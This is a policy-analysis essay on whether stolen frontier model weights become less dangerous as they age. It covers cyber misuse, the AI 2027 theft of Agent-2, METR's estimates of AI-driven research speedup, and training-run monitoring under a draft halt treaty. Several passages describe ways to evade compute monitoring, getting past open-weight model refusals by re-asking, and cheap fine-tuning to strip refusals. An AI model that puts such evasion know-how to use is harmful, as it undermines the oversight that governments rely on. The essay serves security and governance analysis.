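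Results like these are why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to vetted defenders. Under Project Glasswing, about 50 partners used the model to look for flaws in critical software before attackers could use similar models to exploit them. The plan depends on the weights not being stolen. A thief who copies a restricted model gets abilities the developer thought too dangerous to sell, while most potential victims can't use the model to check their own systems.

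### The race between patching and attack

In October 2026 defenders narrowly beat attackers to bugs in PHP, a programming language that some 70% of websites use. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) traces the trouble to 2024, when researchers found several worrying bugs that nobody fixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 researchers at Calif used AI to help develop attacks that worked, and reported them to the foundation that maintains the language.

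The foundation released its fixes on 21 October. Several security companies had already seen attempts to exploit the flaws (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*). By 30 October, Whittaker judged that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. In OpenAI's view, frontier AI found the problem before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

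This gives the ageing argument some support. People with good models and honest intentions found the flaws, and every server that installed the fix became harder to attack with any model, stolen or not. But they were partly lucky to find them before a thief did. A thief with a model as good as the researchers' could have worked from the same bugs and told nobody. The bugs had also been in the code for more than a decade, and software presumably contains many others that will stay harmless only until a model can exploit them.

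A published security fix can also help attackers for a while, because it reveals information about the flaw. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks after the developers had published them but before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, even though it lags behind the frontier on cyber skills. Anthropic reports similar results for Mythos Preview, which built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. Anthropic's public models could also do some of this with their safeguards off.

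Progress at the frontier can therefore make an old model more dangerous before making it less dangerous. As newer models find more flaws, software companies publish more fixes, and each fix gives attackers another chance to use the old model against anyone who is late to update. In the notation above, R(t) first falls for people who haven't installed the fix, and rises only when they install it.

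The NCSC's findings from November suggest that attackers are already doing damage without the best models. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using automated tools built for testing an organisation's defences, and ran them on cheap open-weight models or on commercial models they had bought access to from illegal resellers. Attackers reportedly used the most prominent tool in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

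These attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The tools were also easy to detect, though the agency warned that later ones might not be. They gave attackers speed, persistence and low cost. An organisation that has left a weakness unfixed for years is in danger from any model that can find it, and a stolen frontier model would be able to find such weaknesses for a long time.

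### How chips limit the number of copies

A thief gets all of a model's ability but none of the developer's chips. The number of copies that can work at once is roughly the number of chips times the tokens each chip produces per second, divided by the tokens per second each copy uses. The developer and the thief run the same weights, so if their chips are similar, a thief with a tenth of the developer's inference capacity can run a tenth as many copies.

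An H100 running at 20% of its peak speed produces about 100 tokens a second from a model with a trillion weights. If each copy works at 50 tokens a second, a developer with a million H100s for inference can run two million copies. A thief with 100,000 H100s can run 200,000 copies, and a hidden site with 5,000 can run 10,000.

The comparison overstates the developer's advantage in one respect. The developer rents most of its copies to customers, who mostly use them for things other than security, while the thief can use every copy to attack the same target. If the developer and its customers use 2% of its capacity to find and repair flaws, that is 40,000 copies, a fifth of what the thief can run on 100,000 chips.

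How much the limit matters depends on the use. The AI Security Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its 32-step attack, and estimated that an attempt of that length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A site with 5,000 H100s could make more than 400 such attempts a day with a trillion-weight model, which is ample for a spy agency with a few hundred important targets.

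Surveillance of a whole population takes far more computing. Suppose 100 million people each send 50 30-token messages a day. Reading them all with the same trillion-weight model would occupy about 17,000 H100s around the clock. A model with 10 billion weights, a size anyone can download, could do a first sift on about 170 H100s. For this use, the number of chips needed limits what the stolen model can do and also reduces the reason to steal it.

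The number of copies of the model hardly matters for making a biological weapon. A small group needs correct answers to a limited number of questions, and a handful of chips can produce them. The group would still need a laboratory, materials and practical skill, which more copies cannot supply.

### What a decisive misuse would require

The objection to premise 3 is strongest if one stolen model is enough for some decisive act, but writers seldom define "decisive". An act could reasonably be called decisive if it permanently changes the balance of power, or does irreparable damage, before people with better models can stop it. The model must be capable of such an act, the thief must have the means to use the model, and the effect must outlast the model's lead.

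Amodei's post describes two dangers that can be compared with this definition. The one he considers more serious is that an authoritarian government builds more powerful models than America's and uses them for "permanent military superiority" or for very deep repression at home. The other is the use of powerful models in cyberattacks or biological attacks. Amodei adds that the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. A stolen model would also be held in secret and limited to those users, but the state would not have had to train it.

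| Scenario | Does the thief need to stay ahead of rivals? | What could undo the effect later? | Could one ageing stolen model be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent military superiority | Yes | Rivals' newer models and weapons | Only if the thief quickly turns a short lead into a lasting one |
| Deep repression at home | No | Little that anyone abroad can do | Yes, but home-made or free models may do much of the work |
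| Release of a pandemic-level virus | No | Vaccines and treatments, probably years later | Yes, if the model has the ability and the attacker has the laboratory skills |
| Large-scale cyberattack | Only ahead of the repairs | Repairs, backups and government action | Seldom, outside a war |

Amodei's military scenario supports the ageing argument because it explicitly requires models better than America's, which a country that steals one model and then falls behind doesn't have. The repression and virus scenarios count against the argument because neither depends on how the thief's model compares with others.

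Cyberattack is harder to classify. Alexander thinks that criminals with powerful free models would do billions of dollars of damage, that everyone would then panic, and that governments would act long before the internet collapsed. That seems right for criminals, who try to make money as soon as they can and attract attention by doing so. A state could instead break into many networks quietly and wait to use all its access on a single day. Alexander makes an exception for a superintelligent AI that hides until it is ready to strike, but an intelligence service with stolen weights could do the same.

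### If a free model will catch up anyway

The strongest defence of premise 3 is still that free models will match the stolen one within months. The hardware needed for a given level of performance also shrinks. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

But defenders can use those months to prepare. AISI calls the gap between closed and open models a "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get the same abilities without the safeguards. Theft can shorten or eliminate this time. Defenders got Mythos Preview in April 2026, and a comparable open-weight model followed about five months later. A thief who stole the weights in May would have been one month behind defenders, while one who stole them in February would have been two months ahead.

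Theft of an unreleased model therefore shortens the warning and also gives the attacker a head start. If nobody notices the theft, defenders don't know that they are behind.

Theft also removes the safeguards, but this argument, like the one about time, applies only until a free model is as good as the stolen one. After that, the thief's lack of safeguards is no longer an advantage, because open-weight models have few safeguards that last. AISI found that they hardly got in the way of its tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but the testers got round this by asking again.

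The reply based on open-weight models also depends on somebody continuing to publish weights at that level. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to American frontier performance, set off a public quarrel over this in July 2026. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed it, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls Anthropic the most prominent holdout.

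Amodei responded that Anthropic had never asked for a ban, but that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. A company can later withdraw a closed model or add safeguards to it, but it cannot do either once the weights are public. He therefore wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and admits that the requirement would have to include China to be effective.

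The letter concedes that developers can't control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. It adds that relying only on closed models doesn't guarantee safety, because "they can be breached". The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help protect itself during a breach this year. In the same article, Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI counters that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

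Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or products built on open ones. The letter is right that if a state steals a restricted model, the attacker has it and most defenders don't, which is the worst distribution of access. But publishing the weights would give every attacker the abilities that theft gives to one. A better response would be to widen defenders' access to the model while keeping its safeguards for everyone else, which again requires somebody to notice the theft.

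Amodei's proposal would also make stolen weights more valuable. If tests kept the most dangerous open-weight models off the internet, the thief's advantage would last much longer, because no free equivalent would appear a few months after the theft.

### What the warning time has been worth

Software makers, at least, have used the time to strengthen defences. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months. Software makers then issued patches at record rates (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By November, according to the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the project that maintains the core of the Linux operating system had patched more than a thousand in a month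 (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

Officials had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws when Horne spoke on 3 November. Three weeks later the NCSC reported the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements are compatible if attackers were mostly using old weaknesses rather than the newly discovered flaws, as the NCSC's description of the attacks suggests. In that case the months of warning helped companies repair their products, but did much less for organisations that had ignored basic security advice for years.

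The timing also fits the idea that defenders had a temporary head start. They got Mythos Preview in April, and attacks began to rise in September, about when a comparable open-weight model appeared. This coincidence is weak evidence, and the NCSC partly attributes the rise to the spread of ready-made attack tools. The size of the danger is also uncertain. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the October alarm over PHP and other flaws found by AI was a real emergency or an overreaction. If it was an overreaction, the early warning prevented less harm than it seemed to.

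Defenders also have to patch the flaws they find, which can take longer than finding them. *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched* describes this problem in the first results from Project Glasswing, published in May. Extra months of access to a strong model help less when defenders are waiting for engineers to write and test repairs, or for customers to install them. The NCSC's Dave Chismon adds that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, because ideas for autonomous AI defence are not mature enough to rely on.

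Alexander doubts that warnings achieve much in politics. He thinks societies hate to prepare for a threat and love to react once it has done some damage, so the first modest disaster will prompt more action than six months' notice. This view assumes that misuse starts small and grows, so that the public sees a minor attack before a major one. Theft is a problem here too, because a thief with an unreleased model could begin with abilities that no public model has shown. Alexander admits a similar weakness for biological attacks, which are so rare that AI might go from slightly useful to extremely useful before anyone tries one.

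The warning time is therefore most useful where a few companies can repair a flaw and send the repair to everyone automatically. A browser maker can do a lot in five months. If Amodei is right that defence against a pandemic takes years, five months would be enough for only a small part of the preparation. Preventing the theft does little to protect against a pandemic if a free model with the same ability is released before the vaccines are ready.

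## Using a stolen model to speed up AI research

A team that uses a stolen model for AI research keeps the results after the model is out of date. If the model helps the team find a way to train with a third of the usual compute, the team can use that method on every model it builds afterwards.

Using a stolen model for AI research is a more serious objection to the ageing argument than misuse is. While the model is going out of date, the thief can use it to shrink its successor's training run, which is the run monitors are waiting for.

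A thief may also get some of the developer's methods with the weights if, as Banerjee notes, the developer has trained the model on its internal documents. The thief could then ask the model for the trade secrets. A commenter on the post doubted that current models were trained on much of that material.

### The theft of Agent-2

A theft of this kind is a turning point in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025), a month-by-month forecast of how AI might automate AI research. The forecast followed about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Its two main companies, the American leader OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent, are fictional.

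Their research multipliers (how many times faster research goes with AI than without it) apply only to improvements in algorithms, which they take to be about half of AI progress. The other half comes from using more computing power, and AI assistance doesn't speed that up.

By mid-2026 in the story, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power and DeepCent is about six months behind. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once. It could take Agent-1, which makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster, but it decides to wait for a better model, at the risk that OpenBrain will improve its security enough to prevent the theft. In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which can triple the pace of algorithmic progress, and uses it only internally.

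In February, the attackers use an insider's administrator credentials to get into about 25 servers that run copies of Agent-2. They extract the encryption keys that protect the model while it is in use, and copy about 4% of a roughly three-terabyte file from each server. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours. An AI system that monitors OpenBrain's network traffic detects the transfer, so the company and the White House soon learn of the theft. The government sends military and intelligence staff to tighten security and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent. These do little damage because DeepCent has cut its main site off from outside networks.

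In *AI 2027*, DeepCent now has OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2, but only about half of OpenBrain's computing power. The other American companies together have about five times as much as DeepCent. DeepCent's chips are also worse on average, and they are of several kinds that are hard to connect. Agent-2 is good at this sort of engineering, and within about a month DeepCent uses its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans use theirs.

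Meanwhile, OpenBrain uses Agent-2 to build Agent-3, which raises OpenBrain's multiplier to 4 in March and 10 by June. By August, DeepCent has put the stolen model to work and trained it further, but is still progressing at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. DeepCent's multiplier is 10 and America's is 25. DeepCent is two months behind, has lost its last spy inside OpenBrain, and will have to train its own models from then on.

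The theft has cut DeepCent's lag from six months to two, but OpenBrain now makes much more progress each month. Its multiplier rises from 10 to 25 over the summer, so two months of its research equal between 20 and 50 months of ordinary algorithmic progress. Six months at a multiplier of 1.5 would have equalled nine months. On this rough measure, DeepCent is further behind after the theft than before it.

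The story is less informative about monitoring, because DeepCent doesn't hide its main site, which has the equivalent of five million H100s by August and draws four gigawatts. American officials know where the site is but have no good way to stop what happens there. Chinese diplomats show some interest in an arms control treaty, but nothing comes of it. Kokotajlo and colleagues give a reason to expect a thief to stay behind, but they don't test whether a thief could train a successor without being detected.

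Several of their premises have held up well. Chinese models trail the American frontier by roughly the lag they assumed. Epoch AI puts China's share of AI computing power at about 10%, close to their 12%. They expected the leading company to have reached security level SL3 by mid-2026, and the recent press reports put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below it. They also expected China to begin merging its AI companies into a single effort in 2026, but there is little public sign of that, and Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba still release rival models.

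Estimates of the timing have moved in both directions. Kokotajlo and colleagues always described 2027 as the single most likely year, with later medians, and in July 2025 they moved their median date for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. In *AI 2027*, overall progress doubles in March 2027, when the algorithmic multiplier reaches 4. But in October 2026, METR found at Anthropic that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, which Mowshowitz judges to be several months ahead of the scenario.

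### From research labour to research speed

A stolen model mostly supplies labour. It can write code, read papers, suggest ideas and run experiments, but the experiments still need chips. A simple way to combine the two is

research speed = L^a × K^(1 − a)

where L is the amount of research labour and K the computing power available for experiments, each relative to what the thief had before. The exponent *a*, between 0 and 1, is the importance of labour. If *a* is 1, chips don't matter, and if it is 0, extra labour achieves nothing. Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas function.

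Suppose the stolen model multiplies the thief's research labour by 5, the number of chips stays the same, and *a* is 0.5. Research speed then rises by a factor of √5, or 2.24. If algorithmic efficiency would otherwise have tripled each year, it now grows by a factor of 3^2.24, or 11.7, each year. The compute needed for a given result falls tenfold in about 11 months instead of 25.

The table gives the number of months that a tenfold fall takes under other assumptions.

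| Research labour multiplied by | *a* = 0.25 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help) | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 23 | 21 | 19 |
| 2 | 21 | 18 | 15 |
| 5 | 17 | 11 | 8 |
| 10 | 14 | 8 | 4 |

The effect is negligible in the upper left of the table, where the thief saves two to four months out of 25. It is also small if the thief already has a model nearly as good as the stolen one. If the thief's own model multiplies research labour by 4 and the stolen one by 5, the theft increases labour by only 25%, and research goes 12% faster at *a* = 0.5.

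Chips that run the stolen model can't also run experiments, but the loss may be small. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) expected a leading company in 2027 to use only 5–10% of its computing power to run AI researchers and about 35% for experiments. If running the model takes a tenth of the chips the thief would otherwise use for experiments, the factor of 2.24 falls to 2.12. If it takes half, the factor falls to 1.58.

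A bigger weakness of the calculation is that the yearly tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from the whole field, not from any single team. A thief picks up much of that progress from published papers, new hires and espionage. Suppose a quarter of the improvements the thief uses come from its own research and the rest arrive at the usual rate. Making its own research 2.24 times as fast then makes overall progress only 1.3 times as fast, and the tenfold fall takes 19 months. A large national programme would gain more from the theft because it would do more of its own research.

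Progress in algorithms must also reach a limit. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a research multiplier of 100, at which the cost of training a model like GPT-4 would halve every few days, but perhaps only five to ten times before reaching hard limits. If the compute needed for a result that takes 10^27 FLOP today halved as many times, it would fall to between about 3 × 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP. A training run of either size would fit in a data centre too small for satellites to find reliably.

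### How much faster AI makes research

The most careful experiment on whether AI tools speed up developers is an early one, a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI tools and others without, and the tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%). In a February update, METR (2026) found some evidence of a speedup in a later round but considered it very weak evidence of the size. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who took part. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says some developers also stayed away, or held back tasks, because they expected AI to make the work go faster. Others ran several AI agents at once, so the time they spent on each task was a poor measure of the speedup. The true speedup was probably larger than the raw data suggest, but this trial cannot show how large.

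People's own estimates are higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and its speed by 3. Looking back to March 2025, they put the multiplier for value at 1.3. METR's trial found that developers worked more slowly with AI at around that time. The trial involved different people and tasks, but the comparison is a reason to suspect the survey answers are too high.

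Anthropic's staff surveys have the same problem. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responds to staff estimates of a fourfold productivity gain from the Mythos model, and asks what question staff were given and how long they spent answering it. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) gave the staff survey little weight because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

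In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa used output to estimate the productivity gain instead. Anthropic's researchers were producing about eight times as much code as before. If coding used to take half of their time, and coding and other work combine as in the formula above, each researcher gets 8^0.5 = 2.83 times as much done. Other standard formulas also gave more than 2. All of these results assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. The gain could easily be smaller, because when code takes almost no effort to write, people write a lot that they wouldn't have bothered with before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

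METR's assessment of Anthropic avoids some of these difficulties because it measures the models that the research produces. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included.

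METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the obvious rival explanation, did not account for the speedup.

The finding is easier to believe because it wasn't simply what Anthropic wanted to announce. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report had a central estimate just below two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed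 Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a forecaster who follows these questions closely, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

If the overall pace of progress has doubled, AI must be multiplying research labour by much more than two. Cotra (2026) estimates the multiplier in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* by working backwards through the same formula. Progress also comes from more training compute, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Improving them takes experiments as well as labour, so if *a* is 0.5, labour must have grown by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easiest discoveries sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten. Anthropic staff informally put their own speedup at about twelve. Cotra works at METR but had no part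 in the assessment.

The match between ten and twelve is weaker evidence than it seems, because squaring an uncertain number makes it much more uncertain. If overall progress is 1.4 times as fast, and algorithms normally account for half of it, then algorithms are improving 1.8 times as fast and labour has grown only about threefold. A labour multiplier anywhere from three to ten would fit the public evidence. At *a* = 0.5, a thief who got the same benefit would wait 8 to 14 months for the compute needed for training to fall tenfold.

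### What the models still do badly

Tests on individual tasks help explain why surveys, trials and company data disagree. Kinniment and colleagues found that the best models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. The models are weaker where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

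Epoch AI found something similar when it tested models on its own work, including planning research projects and designing graphics. Its staff judged the results by the standard they apply to one another. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best two models averaged 65%. In the November round, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index. Two Claude models did analyse a data centre as well as a contractor.

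On the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had difficulty picking out the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. These weaknesses are compatible with a large speedup at Anthropic, where expert researchers choose the questions and catch the mistakes. A stolen model should therefore help most where good researchers can already direct it, as in a state with its own AI industry. An intelligence service with a few hundred engineers and no one who has trained a frontier model would get much less from it.

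The thief may also get less out of the weights than the developer does. Anthropic's researchers have tools built around their models and enough chips to run them heavily. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says AI companies use their own models with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as the public does. Banerjee's example, in which a stolen model with a multiplier of 5 speeds up the thief's research fivefold, therefore overstates the speedup.

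### Whether scarce chips hold research back

The formula used so far lets extra labour make up for missing chips indefinitely. At *a* = 0.5, a hundred times the labour always gives ten times the speed. Sceptics find this implausible because the leading companies already keep their chips busy, so more ideas would only lengthen the queue of experiments. On this view, the supply of chips soon limits the speed of research, however much labour is added.

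A more general formula covers both possibilities:

research speed = (a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists measure this as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). The Cobb–Douglas function has an elasticity of 1. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarcer input caps the speed. The table keeps the number of chips fixed and *a* at 0.5.

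| Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 5 times the labour | With 10 times | With 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 3.16 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.62 | 4.33 | 30 |

With only five times the labour, the elasticity has only a modest effect unless it is very low. The compute needed for a given result falls tenfold in 15 months at an elasticity of 0.5, compared with 11 months at an elasticity of 1. The dispute over elasticity matters far more for predictions of runaway progress, in which labour grows a hundredfold or more, than for estimates of what a thief could do with a 2026 model.

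Kokotajlo and colleagues expected in 2025 that limited compute would severely reduce the speedup from AI researchers but not eliminate it. In their scenario, which rests on judgement rather than measurement, Agent-3 gives OpenBrain the equivalent of 50,000 copies of its best programmer, each working at 30 times human speed, but the pace of algorithmic progress only quadruples. By September 2027, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 thinking at 50 times human speed, each better at AI research than any person. They speed up progress only about fiftyfold because they spend so much time waiting for experiments.

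The best evidence from 2026 counts against a tight limit at present speeds. Overall progress at twice its old rate implies that algorithms are improving about three times as fast as before, or 2.6 times if AI caused only 80% of the change. Both figures are above 2, the maximum research speed that any amount of labour could achieve with an elasticity of 0.5 and *a* at 0.5. Lorica reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The sceptics could still be right if the true figure is the lower one that METR got from all developers, which implies that algorithms are improving about 1.8 times as fast, just under the ceiling.

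A thief with fewer chips might face a bottleneck even if Anthropic does not. A country with many good engineers but few chips gains less from extra labour if the elasticity is below 1. In the formula this means a lower *a*, and at *a* = 0.25 even ten times the labour only cuts the wait from 25 months to 14. A thief who can run only small experiments may also fail to recognise the best methods, because some of the biggest past gains in efficiency showed up mainly in large runs.

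However, a thief short of chips has an especially strong reason to look for methods that need fewer of them. In the scenario, DeepCent first uses Agent-2 to get more out of the chips it already has, which takes engineering and testing but no large experiments. Such gains reduce the number of chips needed to train a successor but not the number of operations, so a compute threshold would not detect them.

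### Why the thief doesn't have to overtake anyone

The developer whose model was stolen still has it, and probably has more chips to run it on and a better model on the way. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a plausible scenario in which DeepCent has stolen a model from OpenBrain. On the simple formula with *a* at 0.5, having half as many chips would leave DeepCent at 71% of OpenBrain's research speed if its AI labour were equally good. Their multipliers, 10 for DeepCent and 25 for OpenBrain, put it at 40%. This lower figure implies that DeepCent's AI labour is only about a third as productive as OpenBrain's, as one would expect once OpenBrain has moved on to Agent-3.

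This reply shows that the thief probably won't take the lead, but not that monitors will detect the successor, because satellites and inspections are used to count the thief's chips, not to measure how far it is behind the frontier. If OpenBrain's research goes 25 times as fast as normal and DeepCent's goes 10 times as fast, DeepCent falls far behind, but the compute it needs for a given result still shrinks 10 times as fast as it used to.

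The table applies this to a successor that would take 10^27 FLOP to train with today's methods. It shows how many H100s the thief would need to train the successor in six months, for different delays between the theft and the start of training.

| Months after the theft | Ordinary research speed | 1.5 times as fast | 2.24 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92,000 | 70,000 | 47,000 |
| 12 | 53,000 | 31,000 | 14,000 |
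| 18 | 31,000 | 14,000 | 4,000 |
| 24 | 18,000 | 6,000 | 1,200 |

Satellites become unreliable at detecting clusters smaller than about 10,000 H100s. The cluster needed to train the successor stays above that size for 30 months at ordinary research speed, 20 months at 1.5 times that speed, and 13 or 14 months at 2.24 times. These figures assume the field's threefold yearly improvement, which a thief working mostly alone would not match, so the real times are probably longer. Estimates of the ordinary rate vary so widely that the choice of estimate matters at least as much as any speedup from the stolen model.

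The theft causes only part of the change. Suppose that a free model as good as the stolen one appears eight months after the theft, and that until then the thief's next best model would have multiplied its research labour by 2.5. Without the theft, its research would have gone 1.58 times as fast for eight months and 2.24 times as fast after that. The number of H100s needed to train the successor would then have dropped below 10,000 after about 16 months, a little over two months later than with the theft. In general, the theft brings that date forward by the length of the stolen model's lead over the alternatives, multiplied by 1 − (research speed with the next best model ÷ research speed with the stolen model), so never by more than the lead itself.

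This makes the theft somewhat less worrying, but it hardly improves the outlook for monitoring. If free models let every state with enough researchers shrink its training runs at the same rate, the successor's training run still becomes too small to detect, just a couple of months later. The theft matters more if the stolen model's lead is long, which might happen if developers stopped releasing their best models for research or governments kept strong open-weight models off the internet.

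How soon the training run becomes too small for monitors to find also depends on what the thief wants the successor for. Accelerated research also moves the frontier faster, which makes it harder for a thief to stay within a year of it. Suppose the developer's labour multiplier is 10, the thief's is 5, *a* is 0.5, and the largest training runs grow fivefold a year. Two years after the theft, the thief would need about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP to match the frontier of a year earlier, slightly more than the successor in the table would need today. Monitors would have a reasonable chance of finding the chips for that. A thief who wants one particular ability, at a level the frontier passed long ago, could train for it in the same month with a hundredth of the compute.

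## What happens to ageing when the frontier is held back

A stolen model becomes outdated only because other people keep training better ones. Many supporters of training-run monitoring want it so that governments can slow or stop that training. If governments do so, the stolen model ages more slowly or not at all. Ageing therefore helps most under the weakest kind of monitoring, in which companies report their runs and keep training as before.

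### How a slower frontier helps the thief

From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the frontier moves 8 points every four months, a model stolen at the frontier falls 8 points behind in that time. If an agreement halves the pace, the stolen model takes eight months to fall that far behind, and under a complete halt it never does.

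The 8 points and four months measure a gap between two groups of models, so treating them as a rate of progress is a simplification. Epoch AI separately estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which makes 8 points about seven months of progress. Recent scores don't settle which pace is the better guide. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that OpenAI's model led this autumn with a score of 166, which fits the slower pace. But Bogaart and colleagues report a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, which fits the faster pace better.

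| Frontier's pace after the theft | Months until the stolen model is 8 points behind, at 24 points a year | At 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 | 7 |
| Halved | 8 | 14 |
| Cut to a quarter | 16 | 27 |
| Halted | Never | Never |

A halt that starts after the theft keeps the gap at the size it has reached by then. If the gap grows by two points a month, a thief who copies the best model two months before a halt stays four points behind for as long as the halt lasts.

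A limit on computing power alone might roughly halve the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027* attributes about half of that progress to better algorithms, which would keep improving unless governments restricted research too.

A halt also stops the stolen model from ageing by the other measures. Open-weight developers can't train anything better either, so the thief keeps any lead over free models. The cost of training an equal model stops falling if governments restrict research on algorithms and chips, and even if they don't, nobody can legally train one.

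### How a draft treaty treats models that already exist

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published a complete draft agreement for such a halt. MIRI is a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. The ban would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

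The draft lets people keep using existing models. It treats further training of them as post-training, which it bans above 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that were already trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many were open-weight, so governments couldn't stop people from using them, but they could stop anyone from changing them much.

The post-training limit would also restrict what a thief could do with stolen weights. If a thief updated a model trained with 10^27 FLOP using 4% of that compute, the share DeepSeek used for R1, the update would be 400 times the limit. The draft would therefore close the gap that European law leaves for large updates. Small updates would still be legal. Training a trillion-weight model on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which is probably enough to remove the model's refusals and wouldn't require approval.

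Running the stolen model would be harder to prevent. The draft requires owners to put any cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, in a declared facility, where inspectors check that nobody is using it for forbidden training. Running old models there is allowed. Inspectors might ask operators to declare their workloads and then rerun a sample of them, so a state would have to disguise what it was running. But the draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues mention military and intelligence sites, where a stolen model would most likely be.

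A thief could also stay below the 16-chip limit. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for a trillion weights stored at one byte each. At the speeds assumed earlier, they could run about 32 copies of the model. The draft forbids states from splitting up clusters to avoid the rule, but Scher and colleagues expect that groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

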